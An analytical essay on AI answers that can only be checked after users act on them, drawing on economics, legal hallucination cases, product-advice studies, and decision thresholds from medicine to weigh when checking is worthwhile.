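# Designing AI answers for decisions that must be made before the answer can be checked

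## Answers that can be tested only by acting on them

People ask AI systems many questions whose answers they have to act on before they can find out whether the answers are right. A traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for a week abroad, and the chatbot answers that she does not. She buys a flight, books a hotel and takes the week off work. Nothing that happens in the meantime tells her whether the answer was right. An airline clerk may catch a mistake at check-in, but a boarding pass does not settle the matter either: IATA, the airlines' trade association, warns that immigration officers can still send a passenger back and have the final say on who enters. So she learns the truth at a desk in another country, as a man did at Heathrow in March 2023 when, according to a decision of the Nova Scotia Courts, a border agent noticed that his visa began eleven days later. (No AI had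 a part in his mistake. The problem is much older than the technology.)

Late verification means that a user can learn whether an answer is correct only after committing money, time, health or legal standing to it. This happens when a patient agrees to an operation, a lawyer files a brief or an official signs a purchase contract. How bad it is depends on how long it takes to learn whether the answer was right, how much money, time or effort it would have taken to find out sooner, and how much the user can recover if the answer was wrong.

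### Delay, the cost of checking, and recovery

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the delay before an error shows "feedback latency". In their examples, it ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. They calculate the cost of verification as the wage of the expert who vouches for the work, multiplied by the latency and divided by the expert's experience. Latency raises the cost because the expert bears the risk for as long as an error can stay hidden, even if the checking took only an afternoon. Experience lowers it because an experienced expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting. But experienced experts also charge more, and if their fees rise faster than their experience shortens the wait, hiring one raises the cost of verification.

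That formula suits an investor but fits the traveller badly, because it treats every answer that is slow to be proved right or wrong as hard to check. She finds out in six weeks whether her answer was right, but she could have learned most of that from the embassy's page in five minutes. The formula should therefore count the effort of an advance check, meaning any test of the answer that she makes before committing herself, separately from the delay.

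The effort needed to check an answer varies enormously. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of both extremes. A sudoku that takes a long time to solve can be checked in moments, while a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei also points out that work done up front can make checking easier. For example, an answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to mark. An embassy's page or a database of court decisions is a sort of answer key, and it can help without being perfect. The page gives the rule, but an officer applies it, so checking the page makes the traveller more confident but not certain.

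Commitment, in the strict sense, is the part of what a user puts at stake by acting that she cannot recover if the answer proves wrong. A non-refundable fare adds its whole price to the commitment, while a fully refundable one adds nothing. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on AI agents that carry out tasks for people, lists mistakes that differ mainly in how much can be recovered, from a rescheduling fee for the wrong flight, through an email to the wrong recipient, to a permanently deleted file. The commitment can be modest even when the story is dramatic. Ata relates in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* that an airline turned a couple away from a flight to Puerto Rico after they had relied on ChatGPT, but according to View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa*, this did not disrupt the trip very much.

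An answer can take a long time to test without requiring a large commitment. It takes years to find out whether the bison diet works, but the dieter can stop on any day. Surgery to remove an organ can't be undone, even though the patient may know within a week whether the pain has gone.

### What a buyer can know, and when

Economists have studied the same problem in shopping. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Nelson restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before buying it. She cannot do this for experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna.

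Nelson asked when sellers have reason to mislead. A customer can spot a false claim about a dress in the shop, but the seller can still exaggerate by up to roughly the value of the trip, because the customer has already made it. A customer misled about tuna can mainly respond by not buying the brand again. Both points apply to AI answers. Checking an answer in advance is like the trip to the shop, and as long as it takes any effort, some wrong answers will go unnoticed because checking them isn't worth that effort. Refusing to come back is also a weak response for someone who will have an operation only once.

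Darby and Karni introduced credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge with certainty even after use, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Repairs are the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only a motor adjustment but gets a new engine. The car runs, so the owner knows the problem is fixed, but he cannot tell whether he needed a new engine. Chiu and Karni write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020) that the customer can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. They cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. This is only suggestive, since doctors' families may differ from other people in health as well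 as knowledge.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, classes AI answers as credence goods because people who use a language model as their primary source of expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, name medical, legal and financial services as prominent markets for credence goods, and note that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove.

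That classification fits much medical advice but is too broad for AI answers in general. Nelson's distinction applies to individual qualities of a product, and a single answer can contain every kind. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman in a dispute with her landlord. It cites a precedent, predicts that the judge will accept her argument, and recommends suing over settling. The precedent is a search quality, since she can look it up today. The prediction is an experience quality, because the ruling will show whether it was right. Whether settling would have been better is a credence quality, because nobody will ever know how a settlement would have turned out. It makes more sense to ask which claims in an answer might prove wrong only after the user has acted on them than to ask whether the whole answer is trustworthy.

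### Work that fails cheaply

A programmer who asks for code and already has a test suite, a set of automatic checks with known right results, is in a far easier position. If a test fails, she finds out within seconds and asks again, having lost only that time. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, as Wei says, but anyone can check a solution quickly if the test cases are thorough enough.

Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can verify the output in seconds. If so, many users learned to test an answer by trying it, in settings where a wrong answer did little harm. That habit is risky for a traveler at a border, who could be refused entry if the answer is wrong.

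The contrast is not absolute, because a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of. If a program passes every test and then wipes a customer's records on 29 February, its behavior on that date was checked only after the customer had relied on it.

Wei also concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. This suggests that models will be weakest where users have the most trouble catching errors, unless the developer can check answers sooner than users can. For example, a company can collect every country's official entry rules and grade a hundred thousand visa answers overnight, while each traveller has to wait until the border to find out whether an answer was right. With long-term medical advice, the developer also has to wait for patients' outcomes, which are noisy.

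### Three cases that strain the definition

A lawyer gets a false citation from a chatbot and files it in a brief without looking it up, though that would have taken two minutes. The definition still covers her, because she risked her standing with the court before the error came out. But she could have found the error before filing, so the obvious remedy is to look up the citation first.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who receives advice, updates her beliefs correctly, and then decides how much more information to gather. Her final decision can get worse even though the advice was informative and she was perfectly rational, because the advice displaced a check she would otherwise have made. In an invented example, a lawyer working from memory is 70% confident in a citation, so she looks it up and catches every error. She is 95% confident in a chatbot's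 citation, which is the correct level of trust, and decides that looking it up is no longer worth her time. One in twenty of the chatbot citations she uses is then false, whereas none of the citations she checked were. The paper recommends that audits of AI tools record what people go on to look up and test, as well as what they finally decide. The model can't show whether actual lawyers skip the check because of this calculation or because they trust the chatbot too much.

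Medical treatment poses the opposite difficulty for the definition, because the truth may never emerge. Winand Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily is as well afterwards as one who needed the operation. A bad outcome doesn't settle the question either. A wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something. A single patient may therefore never learn whether the advice was right, but a trial that gives the treatment to a randomly chosen half of its patients can show how often it helps, though not whom it helped. The definition of late verification should include these cases and state that only a comparison of many people can show whether the answer was right.

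Acting on a warning can prevent the user from learning whether it was right. If the chatbot tells the traveller that officers will refuse her passport, and she cancels the trip, she removes the only event that could have tested the claim. If the warning was wrong, she loses a holiday and may still be grateful for the advice, whereas she would have discovered a false reassurance at the border. Complaints from users will therefore overstate false reassurance relative to false alarm, and a developer who uses them to correct a model will make it more cautious without seeing the harm that caution does. Checking the embassy's page before deciding avoids this problem, because it reveals a false alarm as readily as a false reassurance.

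### Calibration, discrimination, hedges and abstention

When a user cannot test an answer in time, she has to rely on how confident the model appears to be. How useful that confidence is to her depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, two in five of the answers it gives at 40% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the measure of discrimination, AUROC, as how often someone would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

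Imagine three models that each answer the same 100 visa questions and get the same 75 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Bets won (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 points | 70% |
| B | 75% on all 100 | 75 | 0 points | 50% |
| C | 100% on 50 answers, 70% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 10 points | 70% |

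Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this case, in which a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the calibration error to zero while right and wrong answers get identical scores. Model C ranks its answers exactly as A does, but every confidence figure is ten points too high, and five of the answers it marks as certain are wrong.

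*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that inflating every confidence score equally leaves their ranking unchanged, and argues that ranking is less useful than calibration once a model is in use. That seems right for the traveller, who has one answer and must decide whether 90% means 90%. But ranking seems more useful to a lawyer who has forty citations and time to look up ten, because she needs to know which ten to check. Model C would serve her as well as A.

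Models also express doubt by hedging, which means making a claim in words that signal doubt about it, as in "you probably don't need a visa". A person or model abstains by declining to answer. Research often counts hedging as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query but includes expressions of uncertainty among its forms. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, instructs its automatic grader to accept clearly expressed uncertainty as an abstention. Published abstention rates may therefore include many hedges.

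The difference between hedging and abstaining is large for someone about to buy a plane ticket. She can act on "You probably don't need a visa," but after "I can't tell you whether you need one," she has to check the embassy's page. The survey also has a category of partial abstention, for replies that combine a statement that the model can't answer with a guess at the answer. Because the guess is a claim, such a reply is a hedge, and she can act on it too.

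## What can be checked in advance in law, procurement, travel and medicine

A traveler can check most of an answer about visas on an embassy's website in five minutes, but few AI answers are that easy to check fully. A lawyer can find out in seconds whether a case exists but may need an hour to tell whether it helps her client. Answers about purchases, trips and treatments also mix claims that are quick to check with others that take longer. The table sorts some typical claims by how a user could check them before acting. Its estimates of the effort involved are rough, because the effort varies a lot with who does the checking.

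| Setting | Claim in the answer | Advance check and rough cost | Loss if the claim is wrong | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | This case exists | Database lookup, seconds | Fines, standing with the court | Lawyer, sometimes client |
| Law | This case supports the argument | Reading it, up to an hour or more | A weaker or lost case | Mostly the client |
| Law | The judge will accept the argument | None | The case | Client |
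| Procurement | The product has this feature | Data sheet, minutes, if the answer names the exact product | Price minus resale value | Buyer |
| Procurement | The product will last and work well | Trial period or other buyers' experience, days to months | Price, plus disruption | Buyer and anyone who depends on the purchase |
| Travel | The place exists, or no visa is needed | Map or official page, minutes | Fares, bookings, a missed event | Traveller |
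| Medicine | This is the usual dose | Label or pharmacist, minutes | Injury | Patient |
| Medicine | This is the diagnosis | Tests or a second opinion, hours to weeks | Delay in treatment | Patient |
| Medicine | This treatment is the better one for you | Only evidence about other patients | Needless harm or a missed benefit | Patient, who may never know |

### Real cases and relevant cases

Different legal mistakes need different checks, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records. A lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist. Free Law Project's lookup is free, and its version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. Somebody still has to read a real case to tell whether it supports the point a lawyer cites it for.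 To find out whether a later court overturned the case, the lawyer needs a citator, an index of how courts have treated earlier decisions, and the established ones require paid subscriptions. If a brief concedes a point that the client didn't need to give up, probably only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice.

The same check can therefore be easy for one person and impossible for another. According to Hicks, most court decisions about AI fabrications concern people who represent themselves, and they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They can look up a citation as fast as anyone, but they needed a lawyer to judge whether the case helps them.

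A model can invent facts as well as law. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt for a brief that contained what the court called "false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses". He was handling the appeal of a man serving life in prison for murder, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, assuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". His brief included made-up police testimony and, it appears, invented statements about what the gunman wore. He told the justices that he hadn't checked the summary against the transcript, Olaque (2026) reported for the television station KRQE in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*.

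The lawyer had the transcript all along. Searching it for each witness's name would have taken minutes and shown which witnesses didn't exist. To find out whether the summary left out testimony that could have helped his client, he would have had to read the whole record, which was presumably the work he wanted to avoid. He also had less to lose from skipping the check than his client did. He lost $5,000 and faces a disciplinary investigation, while his client is appealing a life sentence. A public defender took over the appeal on 2 September.

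*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows that confirming a cited case exists does not establish that a brief describes it accurately. The Delaware Court of Chancery's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* dates the plaintiffs' brief to 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that he removed the quotation marks, kept the false descriptions of the cases, and insisted that the cases were real. Someone who only looked up the citations could have approved the corrected brief.

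This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck the citations himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written review policy and had put more than 200 employees through AI ethics training. His clients still won the fee dispute, so the loss fell mostly on him and on the opponents, who had to check his citations.

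A lawyer's fictitious citations can also hurt the client. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which the plaintiffs' lawyer relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. In September 2026 the federal judge barred him from the case, so the plaintiffs had to continue without him, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Most penalties are smaller. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main public database of such cases in October. Only 158 of them listed a dollar figure above $1. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees.

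Even the smaller sums look large compared with the work of checking citations. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. At two minutes each, looking up 46 citations would take about an hour and a half. Yet the threat of punishment doesn't reliably make lawyers check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it wouldn't happen again and then, as one justice noted, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

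### How often legal research tools are wrong

Court cases can't show how often a tool makes mistakes. Measuring that requires giving the tool a set of questions and grading every answer, including those that would never have caused trouble.

In a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues measured how often leading legal research products hallucinate. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results. Vendors had promoted the method as a cure for invented cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, even if the source was a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting error rates as 17% to 33%.

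Those rates describe products that are now about two years old, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones. They still help explain why a lawyer who uses such a tool has to keep checking its answers. If errors occurred independently at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Newer research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested whole briefs written by AI. As Hicks summarises it, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The summary gives no error rate. Checking that the cited cases exist would catch none of these errors, because the cases are real and the brief reads like ordinary legal writing.

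Judges have noticed a similar shift. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which wrote in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the problem. In a case where a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, another appeals court, quoted by Vaquill, described the risk that remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". If the tools keep improving in this way, the remaining errors will be the ones that take longest to check.

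### Products and reports

Before buying a car, a buyer can look up whether it has four-wheel drive, but not whether it will still start in its sixth winter. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) tested how well models meet requirements that can be looked up. They examined the recommendations of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, in response to requests for advice posted on Reddit in early 2019. For 149 car requests with a firm requirement about the transmission or drivetrain, they compared 3,129 answers with official fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. In 34 answers, the recommended car did not meet the requirement. Half of these came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

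This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers could confirm that the car met the requirement in only 356 answers. They left the other 2,739, nearly nine in ten of the total, unresolved or classified them separately. A car's name often covers several years and versions with different gearboxes, so when an answer doesn't say which one it means, a checker can't tell which specification to look up. Headphones were much easier to check. The researchers confirmed the connection type in 795 of 924 answers and found no conflicts. So a specification is easy to check only when the answer identifies the exact product.

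Hallak and colleagues also list 19 ways product advice can fail, in six groups that follow the steps of producing an answer. A model can misread the facts in the request or treat its own assumptions as the buyer's. It can then set the wrong requirements, overlook suitable products, filter the candidates badly or rank them badly. In one example, a parent needs a car with at least six seats for under $20,000. The model records both facts correctly but then sets the minimum at five seats. The parent could spot this error without knowing anything about cars, provided the answer lists the requirements the model used.

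It is much harder to notice that a product is missing from the list, because a buyer who checks every item learns nothing about what was left out. In the study, one model, Llama-70B, drew up lists of up to 40 candidates for each request. For headphones, 43% of the lists contained none of the products mentioned in the original online replies, compared with less than 5% for laptops. Those replies are an imperfect standard, since some of the products they mentioned may have been poor choices.

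Another test used questions with a clearer right answer. Given a shopping query, one product that matched it exactly and three irrelevant ones, Claude picked the match 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had shortened the product titles and some labels may have been wrong, so not every miss was a model error. They also showed six models their own car recommendation beside one from the online replies, with neither labeled. The models preferred the online recommendation in both orders in 1.9% to 6.5% of comparisons. A buyer can run this check in a minute, but it only tests whether the model is consistent.

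A buyer cannot use these tests to find out about problems that appear after delivery, such as repair bills or a supplier who stops answering the phone. An organisation can reduce its commitment, but not eliminate it, by paying for a trial period or talking to earlier customers.

Buyers of advice may never be able to check much of its quality. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a review of a welfare compliance system to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Either side could have checked the references in a day or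 so before publication. The government department said that the recommendations still stood, but checking references cannot settle that, because nobody will see how the welfare system would have fared under different advice. The refund covered only part of the fee and did nothing for people whom bad recommendations might have affected.

### Trips

Most of the travel claims that have caused trouble were easy to look up. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026) concerns two tourists in Peru who were looking for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. One of them had reportedly paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata, with no guide. A local trek operator saw the itinerary and intervened. More than the $160 was at stake, because, as he warned, bad information can put travellers in serious danger at high altitude in the Andes. The tourists could have checked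 by emailing a local guide like him before paying.

An Australian marketing strategist got as far as a Chilean airport but missed his conference because ChatGPT had told him he didn't need a visa, according to OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025). The summary in that record is AI-generated, which calls for some caution. An Australian minister told what appears to be the same story in *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), citing the traveller's own social media post. The minister recommended the government's travel site, where he said people could reduce their risks with "a couple of clicks". He added that the site also carries warnings about dangerous regions, where a wrong answer could have far worse consequences than a missed conference.

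The Spanish couple who missed their flight to Puerto Rico are a slightly different case. VisasNews reports that they had bought tickets and booked lodging, and learned only at check-in, hours before departure, that they couldn't board without an ESTA, an online authorisation the United States requires of many visitors who don't need a visa. Ata calls the chatbot's advice incomplete, which seems fairer than calling it false, since Spanish tourists generally don't need a visa for a short stay. If the couple had checked only whether they needed a visa, an official page would have confirmed that they didn't, and the airline would still have turned them away. They needed to check which documents they needed to board.

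The traveller usually bears the loss alone, although in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake.

### Doses, diagnoses and treatments

A drug's label gives the usual and maximum doses, so a patient can check a chatbot's figure in a minute or two. But the label can't account for everything about her. If her kidneys are failing or she already takes a blood thinner, the right dose may be lower than usual, and she needs to ask a pharmacist, which still takes little effort.

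Diagnoses take more effort to check. Waiting often shows whether one was right, but sometimes too late. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is a strained muscle. If the pain fades within a week, he has some evidence that the chatbot was right, though many complaints clear up whatever their cause. If the problem is his heart, he may become seriously ill that night. He could find out much sooner with an electrocardiogram and a blood test, but they would mean an evening in an emergency department. That is clearly worth doing for chest pain, but usually not for a mild rash.

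Patients may never find out whether they chose the better of two treatments, as with the appendix that didn't need to come out. A woman with a bad knee who walks well after an operation can't know whether exercises would have done as much, so it is worth asking beforehand whether the recommendation is based on any trials. Researchers testing medical chatbots often avoid this problem by using invented patients for whom doctors have already agreed on the right answer.

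### Why incident lists do not give error rates

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database behind most counts of AI fabrications in court. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court dealt with the fabrications, and Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations or all AI use in filings. He doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

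Such a count does not give a reliable error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to lawyers, divides an earlier count of about 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio warns that the count leaves out errors nobody caught. The denominator is equally flawed, since many of the lawsuits probably involved no AI.

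Calculating a useful rate would require the number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI, which is hard to establish. Brinsa reports that Stanford researchers estimate the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance in Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. On one sample, though, changing a single detector setting moved the flagged share from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. The researchers used documented hallucination cases to calibrate their estimates instead of relying on the setting.

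Trends in the list are also hard to read because some cases are added after their quarter has ended. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models for the decline, and he may well be right. However, the list had 2,184 cases when Vaquill looked on 12 October, and it grew by 150 in about six weeks. If at most 117 of those belong to the fourth quarter, at least 33 came from earlier ones, and the third quarter's figure will probably rise further. The count would also fall if filings misdescribed real cases instead of inventing them, because fewer people would catch the errors, but the filings would be no more accurate.

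Travel stories don't come with a count of all the AI answers travellers received, so they can't give an error rate. In May 2026 the Australian foreign ministry surveyed 2,000 people aged 18 to 30, and one in three had used AI to plan a trip abroad. The minister mentioned one stranded traveller. This doesn't show whether AI travel advice is nearly always right or often wrong, because people don't post videos about correct answers, wrong answers they caught on an official page, or missing documents that no officer asked to see. To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose the answers before anyone knows how they turned out, as Magesh and colleagues did.

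### Cheap checks left undone

An incident report can still show which check would have prevented the harm, and in many of the cases above that check took very little effort. In the cases of the invented precedents, the New Mexico witnesses, the canyon and the Chilean visa, each user could have found the error within minutes, before filing or paying. These cases therefore don't show that users can't verify what AI tells them. The users needed someone or something to run the check far more than they needed a better-calibrated model.

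When a lookup can settle a claim, the software should run it before showing the user the answer. Hicks notes that several popular assistants can already connect to Free Law Project's database and search for real cases instead of guessing. A travel assistant could fetch the official entry rules and show the relevant passage with its date. Relying on users to check has a poor record, even at a Delaware firm with a policy, a training programme and two people assigned to the citations.

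Users also need to know which checks the software has run. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared across eight court filings. She had wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations by itself. A label should therefore name what the software confirmed. "This case exists" could be accurate for every citation in the corrected Delaware brief, whereas "verified" would mislead. A vague tick might make matters worse if it led lawyers to skip reading they would otherwise have done.

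The answer itself can make checking easier or harder. A car recommendation should give the year and version, and list the requirements the model used. Timing also matters. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over authorities that AI had invented, but spared the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. A warning about a citation is more useful while the lawyer is still drafting and has time to read the case than when she is filing.

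No check available before the operation can settle whether the woman with the bad knee needs it, so a standard reminder to verify important information doesn't help her. It would be more honest to tell her this and show her how patients like her have fared with and without the operation.

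## How confident one must be before acting without a check

The traveller can look at the embassy's page before she books, while the woman with the bad knee has to decide without any check. How sure each needs to be depends on what she would gain if the answer is right and lose if it is wrong. For the traveller, it also depends on how much time and effort the check takes.

### The action threshold

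Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller that she doesn't need a visa for a non-refundable trip costing $1,200. The trip is worth $1,600 to her, so if the answer is right she gains $400. If it is wrong, officers turn her away and she loses the $1,200. Staying home counts as zero, and she would stay home if she knew she needed a visa. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, G the gain from acting on a right answer (here $400), and L the loss from acting on a wrong one (here $1,200).

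If she goes without checking, she can expect to gain pG and lose (1 − p)L. Going therefore beats staying at home when

pG > (1 − p)L.

Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so she should go when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting on an unchecked answer is worthwhile. For this trip it is 1,200 / 1,600, or 75%. At 75% she would break even over many such trips, because three gains of $400 cancel one loss of $1,200.

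### When a check is worth its cost

Now suppose she can find out for certain at a cost c of $20, the value of the time it takes to read the embassy's page and phone the consulate. She goes if the answer is right and stays at home if it is wrong, so her expected gain is pG − c.

Checking saves her the loss L whenever the answer is wrong, so it beats going unchecked when c < (1 − p)L, which means p < 1 − c/L. It beats staying at home when c < pG, which means p > c/G. Checking is therefore the best choice when p is between c/G and 1 − c/L, which for this trip are 5% and about 98.3%.

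| Probability that the answer is right | Go without checking | Check first | Stay at home | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$1,152 | −$8 | $0 | Stay at home |
| 50% | −$400 | $180 | $0 | Check |
| 75% | $0 | $280 | $0 | Check |
| 90% | $240 | $340 | $0 | Check |
| 99% | $384 | $376 | $0 | Go |

At 90% confidence, she would be right to go if she had no way to check. But she can check, and going without checking leaves her $100 worse off on average than checking first. Having a cheap check available raises the confidence she needs to go without it from 75% to 98.3%.

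The more a check costs, the narrower the range of confidence over which it is worth buying. Before its cost is subtracted, a perfect check is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. This value is highest at the action threshold, where the two amounts are equal, and its maximum is GL / (G + L), or $300 for this trip. When c reaches $300, the two limits of the checking range meet at 75%. An immigration lawyer who charges $350 to confirm the rule would therefore be too expensive, however unsure the traveler was.

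Verification therefore comes too late, in a precise sense, when every check available before the commitment costs at least GL / (G + L). The user, like the woman with the bad knee, then has only the action threshold to go by.

Unlike a fee, a delay may add nothing to what the traveller pays. If the consulate takes three weeks to reply and the fare rises by $350 meanwhile, she pays the extra only if the answer was right and she still goes. Waiting is then better than going at once if her confidence in the answer is below about 77%. Once the rise reaches $400, her whole gain, waiting is pointless.

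### Origins in decision theory and medicine

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed in 1966 how to calculate the monetary value of information. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, but learning it is worth 27 times as much, because the company then knows how to win the contract. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that rely on stored facts, takes from Howard the principle that a check has value only if it can change the decision. If the traveller intends to fly regardless of what is on the embassy's page, she gains nothing by reading it.

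C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a machine that sorts patterns, such as printed characters, into classes should reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The machine should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error, so the machine should classify only when that probability is above 80%. For the trip, staying at home costs the traveller $400 compared with a successful trip, and a refusal at the border costs her $1,600. The ratio is a quarter, so Chow's rule also gives a threshold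 of 75%.

In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold for treating without further tests in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat at once, and between the two she should test and let the result decide. For a perfect test, these thresholds are c/G and 1 − c/L, where c is the harm of testing, G is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and L is the harm of treating one who doesn't. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between degrees of evidence and a yes-or-no decision to act.

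Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, apply the first threshold to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They estimate that a clot kills 25% of patients without the blood thinner heparin and 2.5% to 7.5% with it. Treatment thus saves at least 17.5 of every 100 patients who have a clot. In the worst case it causes life-threatening bleeding in 5 of every 100 it is given to, so treating pays above 5 / (17.5 + 5), or 22.2%. In the best case they put the threshold at 1.6%. (That figure fits a bleeding risk of 0.37%. The paper prints 0.037%, which would give about 0.16%.)

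Yet according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, most experts recommend these drugs only when the probability of a clot exceeds 95%. The paper's explanation is that doctors may regret causing a bleed more than missing a clot. The availability of scans could also explain part of the gap. If a perfect scan did a twentieth as much harm as needless treatment, scanning first would be better than treating at once whenever the probability of a clot was below 95%. But this wouldn't explain the gap for patients whose scans were inconclusive, who are the paper's main subject.

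The lower threshold has been used in emergency medicine. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate that a blood test for a clot is worthwhile only when the probability of a clot is above 1.8%. In *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008) describe this threshold as the point below which testing should not benefit patients and may even harm them. One danger is radiation from needless CT scans.

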